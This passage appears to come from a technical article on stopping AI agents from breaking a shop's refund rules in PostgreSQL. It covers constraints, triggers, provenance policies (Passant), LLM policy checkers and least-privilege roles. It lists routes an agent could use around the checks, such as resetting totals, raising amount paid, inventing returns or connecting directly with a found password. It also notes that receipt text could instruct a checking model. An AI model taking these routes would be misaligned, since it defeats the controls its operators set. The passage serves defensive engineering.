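A's refund raises `refunded` from 0 to 6,000. B's trigger waits to update the same row. When A commits, PostgreSQL applies B's addition to the new value, which gives 12,000, and the CHECK rejects it. If A rolls back instead, B's addition starts from 0 and succeeds. At Repeatable Read, B first gets error 40001, then the CHECK's error when it retries. The order tool needs no trigger of its own, because lowering the amount paid to 5,000 would break the same CHECK.

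Each refund now requires an extra write to the orders table, and refunds on the same order run one at a time, as they do with a lock. A transaction that refunds several orders can also deadlock with another that refunds them in a different sequence. PostgreSQL cancels one of the two, and its *Serialization Failure Handling* advises considering a retry after a deadlock too.

An agent that can update the new `refunded` column can set it to 0 and refund the order again. Accounts that write to orders should therefore have no permission to change that column, and the trigger function must run with its owner's permissions. A shop that already has refunds must also fill in the column before it can rely on the constraint.

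### Shadow tables

The running total works because each refund belongs to one order, whose row can hold the sum. Some rules have no such row. Suppose the shop keeps gift-card refunds in a separate table, and request numbers must be unique across both tables. A UNIQUE constraint covers only one table. A trigger that searches the other table has the same flaw as before, because two agents can insert the same number into different tables at the same time.

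Kalumin and Deshpande describe the usual solution, a shadow table, which copies just the data that the rule concerns into one place:

```sql
CREATE TABLE request_numbers (request_no text PRIMARY KEY);
```

A trigger on each refunds table copies every new request number into a shared table, where it is the primary key. Other triggers handle changes and deletions. If two agents insert R-20 at the same moment, one into each refunds table, both triggers try to add R-20 to the shared table. The second insert waits for the first to commit and then fails. The database detects the conflict because the primary key's index includes uncommitted rows, which an ordinary query can't read.

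Rule 4 could also use a shadow table, with one row per order for the amount paid and the total refunded, and the CHECK on the table. The two refunds would proceed exactly as they do with the running total. A shadow table makes sense if the shop can't add a column to the orders table, but it needs another trigger to copy changes in the amount paid.

A shadow table enforces a rule on every writer only if triggers maintain it. If the handlers maintain it instead, a script can bypass them and skip the update. PostgreSQL's materialized views, which store the result of a query, can't replace a shadow table because somebody has to refresh them. Each kind of rule also needs its own shadow table design, and removing a shadow table means finding every trigger that updates it.

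The table below shows what happens to order 1002 under each remedy. A always follows the remedy, and the columns differ in what B does.

| Remedy | B follows it too | B sends a plain INSERT at the default level | B sends a plain INSERT at Repeatable Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serializable, set by the handler | B fails, and its retry is rejected | 12,000 refunded | 12,000 refunded |
| Serializable, with the level checked in the trigger | B fails, and its retry is rejected | Rejected at once | Rejected at once |
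| Order lock taken by the handler | B waits, then is rejected | 12,000 refunded | 12,000 refunded |
| Order lock taken by the trigger | B waits, then is rejected | B waits, then is rejected | 12,000 refunded |
| Running total or shadow table kept by triggers | B waits, then is rejected | B waits, then is rejected | B fails, and its retry is rejected |

For rule 4, the running total is the best choice. It works at any isolation level a writer picks, and existing programs need no changes unless they use a stricter level or refund several orders in one transaction. Serializable is more attractive when a database has many such rules, because one setting and one retry loop cover them all.

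### Assertions

CREATE ASSERTION, the SQL command from 1992 that few products support, can state rule 4 directly:

```sql
CREATE ASSERTION refunds_within_payment CHECK (
    NOT EXISTS (
        SELECT 1 FROM orders o
        WHERE o.amount_paid <
              (SELECT SUM(r.amount) FROM refunds r
               WHERE r.order_no = o.order_no)));
```

To enforce a rule declared with the SQL standard's `CREATE ASSERTION` command, the database would have to work out which changes could break the rule, check them and protect the check from simultaneous writes. PostgreSQL doesn't support the command. When a developer raised the idea on the project's mailing list in early 2026 (Magueta, *CREATE ASSERTION*), Tom Lane replied, "Everyone who has looked at that has run away screaming." He cited performance, complexity, deadlocks and permissions. As the standard is written, anyone allowed to read a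 table could apparently block changes to it by creating an assertion that those changes would violate.

Joe Wildish answered in the same thread that researchers had solved much of the performance problem. The database can work out from the assertion which changes could violate it. For example, adding a refund could violate this one, but deleting a refund could not. The database can then put the changed values into the query, so that after a refund on order 1002 it checks only that order. Simultaneous writes are a separate problem, since the method is safe under Serializable but few people use that level.

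In *SQL Assertions / Declarative multi-row constraints*, Koppelaars (2016) told users that Oracle was considering a similar design, and the company has now built it into Oracle AI Database 26ai. After a write, Oracle stores the changed rows in a temporary table, runs quick queries to see whether they could break an assertion, and only then checks them against the full tables. Suitable indexes keep that last step fast.

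Pachot, in *The Doctor's On-Call Shift solved with SQL Assertions*, tested Oracle's SQL assertions on a well-known case of write skew. Every hospital shift must have at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob were both on call and tried to sign off at the same time in separate sessions. Bob's update succeeded and Alice's waited. When Bob committed, Alice's update failed with an error that named the assertion. Oracle had locked a value calculated from the assertion and the shift number, so changes to other shifts would not normally have to wait.

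According to Oracle's *CREATE ASSERTION*, assertions can't contain SUM, COUNT or any other aggregate, which rules out the refund assertion above. They also can't call functions written in Oracle's own programming language, use views or outer joins, nest conditions more than three deep, or refer to the current date or user. Pachot's first attempt counted the doctors on each shift, and Oracle rejected it. The second avoided counting by saying that no doctor may belong to a shift that has nobody on call. A sum of money is much harder to rephrase like that, so a shop using Oracle would probably still need a running total, though it could use an assertion to require an inspection record for every paid refund.

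Oracle supports assertions only at the Read Committed isolation level. Anyone who relies on an assertion should test whether a write from a session at another level fails or succeeds without being checked.

### Constraint indexes

Kalumin and Deshpande's extension to PostgreSQL instead uses structures they call constraint indexes. Each one keeps in memory only the facts needed to check a rule, along with the locks that make the check safe.

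Take the rule from their probe that people, students and instructors, who have separate tables, must not share IDs or email addresses. The constraint index holds a small record for each person, with the ID and the email address, and two lookup tables that lead to it, one by each value. Adding a student goes through these steps:

1. The extension locks the new ID and the new email address until the transaction ends. A transaction adding an instructor with the same address has to wait, although it writes to another table. Every transaction takes its locks in the same order, which prevents deadlocks between them.
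2. The extension looks up both values and raises an error if either is taken.
3. It adds the new record to memory and notes how to reverse that in a journal.
4. The transaction inserts the student into the ordinary table.
5. On commit, the extension discards the journal. If the transaction fails, it works through the journal backwards, and only then are the locks released.

The journal covers whole transactions, so rolling back to a savepoint, a marker that lets a program undo part of a transaction, would need extra work.

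Keeping the structure in memory avoids the disk writes that a shadow table needs, but the structure is lost when the server restarts. The extension then rebuilds it by scanning the tables while normal writes are paused, and stops if it finds a duplicate. For numeric limits, such as five advisees per instructor, the extension keeps a counter instead. The refund limit would need a sum of amounts, and Kalumin and Deshpande leave further aggregate rules like this to future work. They wrote each index by hand but want a compiler to generate them from declared rules.

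They measured the overhead on PostgreSQL 16, with the database on one machine and the clients on another. The database held about 5.7 million records, such as people and content. They tried between 1 and 1,024 clients and reported detailed results for 256, which was close to the server's limit. The table shows some of the results, in thousands of transactions per second. For the shadow tables, which came in two versions, it shows the faster one.

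| Workload | No rules enforced | Shadow tables | Constraint index | Share of unprotected speed kept by the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a person, with unique ID and email | 87.7 | 57.8 | 79.6 | 90.9% |
| Add an address stored inside a person's row | 41.9 | 33.4 | 41.3 | 98.7% |
| Change an adviser, with at most five advisees each | 49.2 | 25.2 | 38.7 | 78.6% |
| Link a person to content, with a limit on both sides | 91.9 | 36.6 | 88.1 | 95.9% |
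| A mixture of operations under several rules | 52.6 | 37.1 | 44.4 | 84.3% |

In tests where constraint indexes enforced every rule, the database ran at 78.6% to 98.7% of its unprotected speed. In one further test, where PostgreSQL's own UNIQUE constraint enforced one of the rules, it ran at 70.4%. The indexes were 1.09 to 2.41 times as fast as the faster shadow table, with the largest gain where a shadow table had to keep two counts for each new link.

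Kalumin and Deshpande did not measure two of the remedies for the refund race, Serializable with retries and explicit locks. They also timed checks that query the tables, both in the transaction and in triggers, but ran them at Read Committed, where write skew can get through. The 2.41 is therefore a gain over shadow tables, and nobody yet knows how constraint indexes compare with Serializable or explicit locks.

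The prototype also doesn't intercept writes that skip its functions. It gives weaker protection than a shadow table maintained by triggers until someone builds the mechanism into the database engine or makes those functions the only way to write.

The shadow-table column is more useful for a shop choosing today. The two workloads with limits on counts are the closest to a running total of refunds. On those, the shadow tables kept only 51% and 40% of the unprotected speed, but that was still at least 25,000 changes per second on one server, far faster than most shops will ever issue refunds.

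## Enforcing rules about where a value came from

Suppose the warehouse records a return worth 30 on order 1001. The customer paid 100 and has already been refunded 60, so 40 is still refundable. An agent misremembers the return's value and inserts a refund of 35. The total stays within what the customer paid, and every constraint and trigger described so far accepts the refund. It still breaks rule 5, which requires the amount to come from a stored return record.

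To enforce such rules in general, the database needs a record of which stored rows a new value was derived from. This record is called provenance. Researchers have worked on provenance since the 1990s, mostly to explain or audit results afterwards. Data Flow Control, a project at Columbia University, uses it to decide whether a query may produce a result.

### Provenance in two tables

Give each row in the orders and returns tables a label:

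| Label | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | orders | Order 1001, 100 paid |
| o2 | orders | Order 1003, 80 paid |
| r1 | returns | Return 71, order 1001, amount 30 |
| r2 | returns | Return 72, order 1001, amount 10 |
| r3 | returns | Return 73, order 1003, amount 25 |

This query adds up the returns on each order:

```sql
SELECT o.order_no, sum(r.amount) AS returned
FROM orders o JOIN returns r ON r.order_no = o.order_no
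GROUP BY o.order_no;
```

The result for order 1001 is 40, and its provenance is r1·o1 + r2·o1. A product means the query needed both rows, here because it joined them. A plus sign separates combinations that contributed to the same result. The result for order 1003 is 25, and its provenance is r3·o2.

These expressions, called provenance polynomials, follow the usual rules of algebra. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (Pintor, Costa and Moreira, 2025) describes an extension that also keeps the amounts. The total for order 1001 becomes (r1·o1)⊗30 + (r2·o1)⊗10, where ⊗ links each amount to the rows it came from. If return 71 was a mistake, setting r1 to 0 and the other labels to 1 gives the corrected total of 10 without running the query again.

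The same result can have more than one expression. A database might add up the returns before joining them to the order, which gives o1·(r1 + r2) instead of o1·r1 + o1·r2. The two expressions are equal, but the first contains three labels and the second four, so the outcome of a rule that counted labels would depend on how the database ran the query. Data Flow Control avoids this by always using the multiplied-out form.

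If the agent types in the refund of 35 as a plain value, no return record appears in its provenance.

### The parts of a policy

Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, present a language for rules about provenance and a program called Passant that enforces them. A policy can have these parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| SOURCE | Names one or more tables. The policy applies only to queries that read all of them. |
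| SOURCE REQUIRED | Makes a write fail if no row from the named table contributed to it. |
| SINK | Limits the policy to inserts and updates on one table. |
| DIMENSION | Brings in other tables that the condition needs, such as a list of users' roles. |
| CONSTRAINT | Sets the condition that each output row must meet, given the rows it came from. |
| ON FAIL | REMOVE drops the offending row and KILL cancels the query. A programmer can also supply a function that, for example, corrects the row. |

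The main example from DAPLab, the Columbia research group behind the project, is an agent that prepares a tax return. The agent reads a table of receipts and adds a row to an expenses table for each one, with an estimate of how much of the purchase was for business. US law lets taxpayers deduct only 50% of the cost of a meal. DAPLab points out that access control can't enforce this limit, because the agent has to read every receipt. A CHECK on the expenses table can't enforce it either, because the purchase's category is in the receipts table. A trigger could look up the category if each expense included its receipt's ID, but somebody would have to write that code for every such rule.

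As a policy, the limit on meals is short:

```
SOURCE Receipts R
SINK Expenses E
CONSTRAINT R.cat != 'Meal' OR E.biz_use <= 0.5
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

A second policy requires every expense to come from a receipt:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED Receipts R
SINK Expenses E
CONSTRAINT R.id = E.id
ON FAIL KILL
```

Suppose the agent processes receipt 3, for a restaurant meal, and estimates that the meal was entirely for business. The second policy accepts the new expense because it comes from a real receipt with the same ID, but the first policy removes it.

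The meal limit needs the second policy to be effective. The limit applies only when a query reads its source, the receipts table, so an agent could avoid it by entering a steak dinner without reading that table. The second policy uses REQUIRED to prevent this.

The second policy also has a gap because it compares only the IDs. An agent could copy the ID of a real receipt and make up the cost. A careful author would add `R.cost = E.cost`. The provenance here tracks whole rows, so it can show that receipt 3 contributed to an expense but not which of the receipt's values the agent used.

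The third policy in the example protects privacy by requiring any figure the agent releases to combine the receipts of at least two users, unless the account has special rights. No constraint or trigger on stored data could enforce this, because the query may store nothing. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), which introduced an earlier version of the language, gives a similar case from US education law. Schools must report test scores separately by ethnicity and other characteristics, so an analyst may read all the scores but may not average them across those groups.

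### Putting the check inside the query

The obvious way to enforce a policy is to record the full provenance of every result and then inspect it. That can be very slow, so Passant changes the query instead. The tax agent might send this:

```sql
INSERT INTO expenses (id, item, cost, biz_use)
SELECT id, item, cost, estimate_use(item)
FROM receipts;
```

In simplified form, Passant sends the database this:

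```sql
INSERT INTO expenses (id, item, cost, biz_use)
SELECT id, item, cost, biz_use
FROM (SELECT id, item, cost, cat,
             estimate_use(item) AS biz_use
      FROM receipts) AS proposed
WHERE cat <> 'Meal' OR biz_use <= 0.5;
```

The new query keeps the category only long enough to test it. If a receipt has no category and the estimate is above 50%, the condition is unknown, and WHERE drops the row, whereas a CHECK would accept it.

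When a query groups rows, the policy's condition has to cover everything in each group. For the privacy policy, Passant can add one line to a report on spending by category:

```sql
SELECT cat, sum(cost)
FROM receipts
GROUP BY cat
HAVING count(DISTINCT uid) > 1;
```

Longer queries follow the same pattern:

1. Passant finds the counts, sums or maximums that the policy needs and the table each one concerns.
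2. It attaches a starting value to each row of that table, such as 1 for a count.
3. It combines those values as the query runs, using multiplication where the query joins rows and addition where it groups them.
4. It filters the final rows by the policy's condition and discards the extra columns.

Steps 2 and 3 calculate the information the policy needs from the provenance without storing the provenance itself. This works for calculations that can be done in pieces and then combined, such as sums. For some conditions that mix columns from several tables, Passant has to use slower methods for part of the query.

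### A policy for refund rule 5

Suppose each refund has a `return_no` column that refers to the warehouse's return record. The shop's policy could be:

```
SOURCE REQUIRED returns R
SINK refunds F
CONSTRAINT F.return_no = R.return_no
       AND F.order_no = R.order_no
       AND F.amount = R.amount
ON FAIL KILL
```

KILL is the better choice here because it produces an error, whereas with REMOVE the statement could succeed without adding a refund.

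The table shows what happens to five versions of the agent's insert. Each one begins with `INSERT INTO refunds (order_no, request_no, return_no, amount)`.

| Rest of the statement | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT order_no, 'R-20', return_no, amount FROM returns WHERE return_no = 71` | Accepted | All the values match the return record |
| `VALUES (1001, 'R-20', 71, 35)` | Rejected | No return record contributed |
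| `VALUES (1001, 'R-20', 71, 30)` | Rejected | The amount is right, but no return record contributed |
| `SELECT order_no, 'R-20', return_no, 35 FROM returns WHERE return_no = 71` | Rejected | The amount differs from the record |
| `SELECT order_no, 'R-20', return_no, 30 FROM returns WHERE return_no = 71` | Accepted | The agent typed the 30, but it matches the record |

As the fourth version shows, the policy has to compare the amounts, because a query satisfies REQUIRED just by reading a return record, even if it then ignores what the record contains.

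Because a sink covers updates as well as inserts, the policy would also block a program that only changes a refund's status from "approved" to "paid", unless its statement also read the return record. The shop could avoid this by keeping statuses in the separate history table described earlier.

For a simple copy like this one, an ordinary foreign key protects the shop about as well. If the refunds table is still empty, the shop can declare:

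```sql
CREATE TABLE returns (
    return_no  bigint PRIMARY KEY,
    order_no   bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES orders,
    amount     integer NOT NULL CHECK (amount > 0),
    UNIQUE (return_no, order_no, amount)
);

ALTER TABLE refunds
    ADD COLUMN return_no bigint NOT NULL UNIQUE,
    ADD CONSTRAINT amount_matches_return
        FOREIGN KEY (return_no, order_no, amount)
        REFERENCES returns (return_no, order_no, amount);
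```

The database then accepts a refund for return 71 only if the amount is 30, whether the agent copied the number or guessed it. The UNIQUE constraint on the new column also prevents two refunds for the same return, which the policy doesn't do. The shop can still use a trigger to fill in the amount so the agent doesn't have to supply it.

Data Flow Control becomes more useful when the result doesn't match any single row. For example, one refund of 40 might cover both returns 71 and 72. Neither return record contains that amount, so this foreign key would reject the refund, but a policy could compare it with the sum of the contributing returns. Rules about reports, such as the privacy policy, are the clearest case for using Data Flow Control.

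Both methods depend on the returns table being accurate. If the agent can add a return record, it can invent a return and then derive a refund from it. The agent's account should therefore have no permission to write to that table.

### Language models as policy checkers

A simpler idea is to have a second language model read each query and judge whether it follows the policy. The Columbia group tested this in several ways.

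For the meal limit, DAPLab used made-up receipts and an insert that assigned deductions to ten of them. The group gave two models, GPT 5.5 and a version of Claude Opus, a description of the rule, the query and its results. It tested several levels of reasoning effort, each with five queries that followed the rule and five that broke it. Neither model got more than 50% right at any setting. GPT 5.5 did better than Opus only because it rejected every query, which guarantees a score of 50% when half the queries break the rule.

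*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports another test, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 checked 13 queries from TPC-H, a standard benchmark for analytical databases, against simple policies such as a limit on the average quantity. The models had an F1 score of only 0.4, where 1 would mean catching every violation without a false alarm. Each check took between 0.8 and 2.2 seconds.

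In both tests, the models probably lacked information they needed. In the TPC-H test they had the query, the policy and the first 100 rows of the result, but not the rows the query had read. Nobody can reliably work out the average quantity behind a total from the total alone. DAPLab likewise notes that a model can't see how data flows through a query. The results are good evidence against asking a model to judge a query from its text and output. They are much weaker evidence about a model that can look up the receipts itself, and newer models may also do better.

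The result was different in a third test, in which Summers and Wu created 1,000 items that could move between three states, A, B and C, only by permitted steps. They ran 1,000 updates, 30% of which were illegal. Given the permitted steps and each update, GPT-5.2 judged all 1,000 correctly. Passant did too, about a hundred times faster. So a model can apply a clear rule when it has the facts, but a perfect score on 1,000 simple updates does not guarantee that it always will.

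### What the rewriting costs

DAPLab reports that a query that normally takes 100 milliseconds takes 100.11 milliseconds with a policy, whereas recording full provenance can make queries 100 or more than 1,000 times slower. The 100.11 figure comes from one TPC-H query, but the fuller measurements in the paper mostly support it.

Summers and Wu ran the benchmark on about 10 gigabytes of data in DuckDB, an analytical database, on a laptop. Their policy never removed any rows, so the database did all the extra work of enforcing it and saved none by processing fewer rows. The rewritten queries took less than 10% longer than the originals, except for one that tested whether matching rows existed. Passant had to turn that test into a full join, which took more work. They also tried four other database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server, on a smaller dataset, and the average overhead was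 close to zero.

Recording provenance was much slower. One method, which adds the source rows to the query's result, made two of the queries take roughly 20 to 750 times as long. Another, built into a modified version of DuckDB, made two other queries take about four to eight times as long. Earlier research found slowdowns above 1,000 times.

Recording full provenance doesn't always add that much overhead. In *ProvSQL*, Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) present a PostgreSQL extension that records it compactly. In their own tests on databases of several gigabytes, queries took about two to three times as long overall, though some slowed less and others more. An organization might accept that for an occasional audit, but probably not for every query.

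The near-zero overhead was for analytical queries that read millions of rows, where one extra condition is negligible. A refund is a single small write, so the test with 1,000 updates is a closer comparison. In that test, the check added a noticeable share of the time because each update involved little other work. Even so, one more comparison is unlikely to matter for a single refund.

If a million users each set their own minimum group size for reports, Passant needs to test only the strictest one. In an experiment with up to a million such policies, the time per query stayed constant. This shortcut works for simple thresholds but not for policies that combine several alternatives.

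### Queries, chains and models that break the trail

Passant covers queries in which adding more input can't make a row disappear from the result. Joins, filters and ordinary totals qualify, but queries that depend on something being absent don't. The shop would soon need such a query, for example to "refund every return that has no refund yet". Researchers haven't agreed on a single definition of provenance for these queries, because a missing refund has no row to label. Passant also doesn't cover recursive queries or calculations over a sliding window of rows. The layer should refuse any query it can't check, because otherwise an agent could avoid a policy by rephrasing its query.

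Policies also apply to one query at a time. An agent could copy the receipts into a temporary table and later fill the expenses table from there. The second query doesn't read the receipts table, so a policy with only the meal limit wouldn't apply to it. The policy with REQUIRED would block the insert, but it would also block a legitimate two-step calculation. DAPLab lists tracking data through intermediate tables as future work.

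Queries that are each permitted can also reveal private information when their answers are combined. Ang and colleagues describe an agent that asks for a department's total travel costs and then for the same total without one employee. Each total combines many people's receipts, but subtracting the second from the first gives that employee's travel costs.

The database also loses track of a value's origin whenever the value passes through the model. An agent typically looks up a return with one tool call, receives the number 30 as text, and writes it into its next statement. The database receives only the literal value. *PACE* (2026) describes a system for controlling agents' tool calls that compares each value in a proposed call with a list of known values and their origins. This can show that 30 matches return 71. But a small number might equally match a quantity or another customer's return,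 so a match is weaker evidence of origin than a derivation inside the database.

Another approach is to make the agent state where a value came from. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) stores the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools as tables and treats each new tool call as an insert. If a policy rejects the call, the agent has to resubmit it as an `INSERT ... SELECT` that takes its values from earlier results, so the database can check their origin. Explaining the rejections also helped agents complete their tasks. The paper leaves longer chains and data flows inside the tools to future work. The system also depends on having the right policies. A model wrote most of them from examples, and some were strict enough to block safe actions.

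Finally, a policy can call a model. If users describe their receipts in their own words, the policy for the meal limit might use a model to judge whether each description refers to a meal. The database still runs the check every time and on the right rows, but the model's answer may be wrong. A user could also manipulate the answer by writing a description that tells the model to answer no. A safer design has the model fill in a category column in advance, so that people can correct its mistakes and the policy reads a stored value. This also avoids a slow model call for every row during the insert.

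### A check outside the engine

Summers and Wu argue that the database engine itself should guarantee these policies. Their prototype, however, rewrites queries before they reach the engine. This makes it easy to use with different databases, but the engine doesn't check the policies and runs any statement it receives. If the shop's agent finds a password and its script connects directly to PostgreSQL, the prototype doesn't rewrite the script's insert, and a refund of 35 goes through.

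The same weakness affects other tools that rewrite queries in the application. jOOQ, a Java library for writing SQL, can automatically add conditions to queries to keep users away from rows they shouldn't access. Its documentation warns that it is "unwise to expect" a very high level of security from this feature and advises adding protection at every layer, including the database.

A rewriting layer can therefore enforce a rule on every writer only if the shop forces all connections through it. Building the rewriting into the database engine would enforce the rule more strongly. ProvSQL already rewrites queries inside PostgreSQL, but to record provenance rather than reject writes. For rule 5, the shop can use the foreign key on the return record, which PostgreSQL checks on every ordinary insert, including one from a script that bypasses Passant.

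## Closing the routes around the constraints

An account that owns the refunds table can drop the foreign key on return records and switch off the trigger that keeps the running total. A shop that relies on constraints therefore has to decide who can change them, who can change the numbers they compare, and who can access the disk that stores the database.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

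Security researchers worked out what a compulsory check needs in the 1970s. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They drew three consequences, which all apply to the shop's database:

- The check has to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal work. Administrators sometimes switch checks off for an import, just when thousands of new rows arrive.
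- The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which rules out a shared login.
- Designers should be wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. A manager may have withdrawn an agent's right to issue refunds since the handler last looked it up.

A study for the US Air Force had already described a component that does such checking. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called it a reference monitor. It compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with what the user has authority to do. Anderson made three demands on it:

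| Demand | Anderson's reason | In a database |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | The check must apply to all programs, including the operating system | The engine tests constraints on SQL writes, but not on changes to the files or disk beneath it |
| Tamper-proof | Nobody can vouch for a check that someone can alter | The agent's account must be unable to change constraints, triggers, the functions they call or the numbers they rely on |
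| Small enough to analyse and test | Someone has to show that it is complete and correct | The shop's own rules fit on a few pages, but the engine is enormous |

No large database engine meets the third demand. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of the time, which had about 100,000 instructions, and PostgreSQL is many times larger. Confidence in the engine comes from long use and testing, which are weaker evidence than proof, as the faulty btree_gist indexes showed. The shop can still review its own constraints, triggers and permissions line by line, which is a good reason to keep them short.

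The shop needs both a reference monitor, which controls who may make a change, and constraints, which check whether the result is allowed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become standard practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive". One likely reason is that an administrator can restrict accounts one at a time, but complete mediation requires knowing every route to the data.

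### Keep ownership away from the agent

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the permissions its job requires. PostgreSQL calls its accounts roles, and the role that creates a table normally owns it. Many applications create their tables and run their everyday queries under the same role, so an agent that uses such an application's connection has the owner's rights over those tables.

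Revoking permissions doesn't solve this. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual's chapter, explains that the right to alter or destroy a table comes with ownership and that nobody can revoke it separately. Members of the owning role inherit it too. The tables therefore need a different owner:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_owner NOLOGIN;
CREATE ROLE refund_agent LOGIN;

ALTER TABLE orders  OWNER TO shop_owner;
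ALTER TABLE refunds OWNER TO shop_owner;
ALTER TABLE returns OWNER TO shop_owner;
ALTER FUNCTION refuse_unpaying() OWNER TO shop_owner;
ALTER FUNCTION keep_refund_total() OWNER TO shop_owner;
ALTER FUNCTION keep_refund_total()
    SECURITY DEFINER SET search_path = public, pg_temp;

GRANT SELECT ON orders, refunds, returns TO refund_agent;
GRANT INSERT (order_no, request_no, return_no, amount)
    ON refunds TO refund_agent;
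```

Nobody logs in as `shop_owner`, but staff switch to it to run migrations. The trigger functions need the same owner as the tables because a function's owner can rewrite it. SECURITY DEFINER makes `keep_refund_total` run with its owner's permissions, which it needs to maintain the running total.

The last statement lets the agent fill in only four columns, and PostgreSQL gives the others their default values. Every refund the agent adds is therefore a draft, which closes the gap that `paid_stays_paid` left for new refunds.

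The table lists what to withhold from the agent's role:

| Withhold | Reason |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the tables, or membership of the owning role | An owner can drop constraints and disable the shop's triggers |
| Superuser status | A superuser can also disable the internal triggers behind foreign keys |
| The right to set `session_replication_role` | One of its values stops ordinary triggers and foreign key checks for the session |
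| TRUNCATE on any table | It empties a table without firing the triggers on deleted rows |
| UPDATE on `refunded` | Lowering the running total makes room for more refunds |
| UPDATE on `amount_paid` | Raising it raises the limit on refunds |
| Writing to `returns` | An invented return would justify a refund |
| Creating triggers, functions or policies | Other users may run the agent's code without meaning to |

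PostgreSQL's *Function Security* gives the reason for the last row and calls tight control over who can define such objects the strongest protection.

Changing the amount paid is an easily overlooked route. If the agent raises it from 100 to 1,000, it can refund 1,000 without violating any constraint, because the stored numbers agree. The order tool needs to lower the amount when a customer removes an item, but never needs to raise it. A column permission can't allow decreases but block increases, so the order tool needs a procedure that only lowers the amount.

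Maintenance work can also bypass constraints. In *BUG #18516*, Muzammil Q reported disabling all of a database's triggers as a superuser in order to copy tables in any order. Turning the triggers back on did not make PostgreSQL check the copied rows, and the broken references were discovered only during a later restore. Deferring the foreign keys until commit would have allowed any order and kept the check. If someone has already disabled a foreign key's triggers, dropping the key and adding it again makes PostgreSQL check the existing rows.

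PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE* also describes the ENABLE ALWAYS setting, which makes a trigger fire whatever the value of `session_replication_role`. It suits `paid_stays_paid`, which only rejects changes, but would be a mistake for `refund_total`, because a second server that receives copies of both tables would then add each refund twice.

### Limit the rows each role can reach

Ordinary permissions apply to whole tables or columns. Row-level security adds policies that decide which rows a user may read or change. It could have stopped the airline agent from charging Bob's card for Alice's bag, provided the database could identify Alice as the user making the request.

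Suppose each order also has a customer number, and trusted code stores the current customer's number in a session setting called `shop.customer_no`. The shop could write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders  ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE refunds ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders TO refund_agent
    USING (customer_no = current_setting('shop.customer_no')::bigint);

CREATE POLICY own_refunds ON refunds TO refund_agent
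    USING (EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM orders o
                   WHERE o.order_no = refunds.order_no));
```

The first policy hides other customers' orders. With that policy alone, the agent could still add a refund to one of them, because foreign key checks ignore row-level security and would find the hidden order. The second policy prevents this. PostgreSQL runs the policy's subquery with the agent's permissions, so it finds only the orders that the first policy allows.

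PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* lists who and what the policies don't bind:

- Superusers, and roles with an attribute called BYPASSRLS, always bypass them.
- A table's owner bypasses them unless someone turns on FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY.
- TRUNCATE ignores them, as do uniqueness and foreign key checks. An error about a duplicate request number can therefore reveal that a hidden refund exists.

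If a table has row-level security and no applicable policy, any other role can't see its rows or make changes to it, which is a safe default. But an update that matches only hidden rows changes nothing and raises no error.

That silence can also disable another rule. *Multi-Tenant AI Agents* (2026), from Cockroach Labs, the maker of CockroachDB, calls FORCE critical because service accounts often have elevated rights. In the shop, FORCE on the orders table would apply row-level security to `shop_owner`, which has no policy. The trigger that adds refunds to the running total would then update no rows, and the refund limit would stop working without an error. The shop can leave FORCE off, since nobody logs in as the owner, or add a policy for that role. Either way, `keep_refund_total` should raise an error if its update changes no rows.

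The earlier trigger that added up an order's refunds has the reverse problem. If it ran with the agent's permissions and a policy hid some refunds, the total would be too low. Checks that read several rows should run with the permissions of a role that can read all of them.

### Give the agent a few procedures for writing

Saltzer and Schroeder described what they called a protected subsystem, a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data and outsiders can only call them at fixed entry points. Stored procedures can serve this purpose in a database. This one requests a refund (PostgreSQL calls it a function because it returns a value):

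```sql
BEGIN;

CREATE FUNCTION request_refund(p_return bigint, p_request text)
RETURNS bigint
LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = public, pg_temp AS $$
    INSERT INTO refunds (order_no, request_no, return_no, amount)
    SELECT order_no, p_request, return_no, amount
    FROM returns WHERE return_no = p_return
    RETURNING refund_no;
$$;

ALTER FUNCTION request_refund(bigint, text) OWNER TO shop_owner;
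REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION request_refund(bigint, text) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION request_refund(bigint, text) TO refund_agent;
REVOKE INSERT (order_no, request_no, return_no, amount)
    ON refunds FROM refund_agent;

COMMIT;
```

The agent supplies a return number and a request number, and the function copies the order and the amount from the warehouse's record. All the constraints still apply to the insert, so a bug in the function can't push refunds above the amount paid.

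For a function that runs with its owner's rights, CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* recommends fixing the search path, which determines where PostgreSQL looks for the names in the code. It also recommends preventing untrusted users from creating objects in the database's schemas and revoking the public right to run the function. PostgreSQL grants that right to every role by default. If the same transaction creates the function and revokes the right, no other role can call the function before the right is revoked. Because `shop_owner` bypasses the row-level policies, `request_refund` should also check that the order belongs to the current customer.

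Microsoft's *The Polyglot tax* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for agents on SQL Server. The agent may run certain procedures and has no direct permissions on the tables. If someone steals its credentials, they can only call those procedures. The table compares this with an agent that sends its own SQL under limited permissions:

| Situation | The agent writes its own SQL | The agent calls a few procedures |
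|---|---|---|
| A write breaks a constraint | The database rejects it | The database rejects it |
| A condition is missing from an update | One statement may change every row the agent can reach | The call changes only what the procedure allows |
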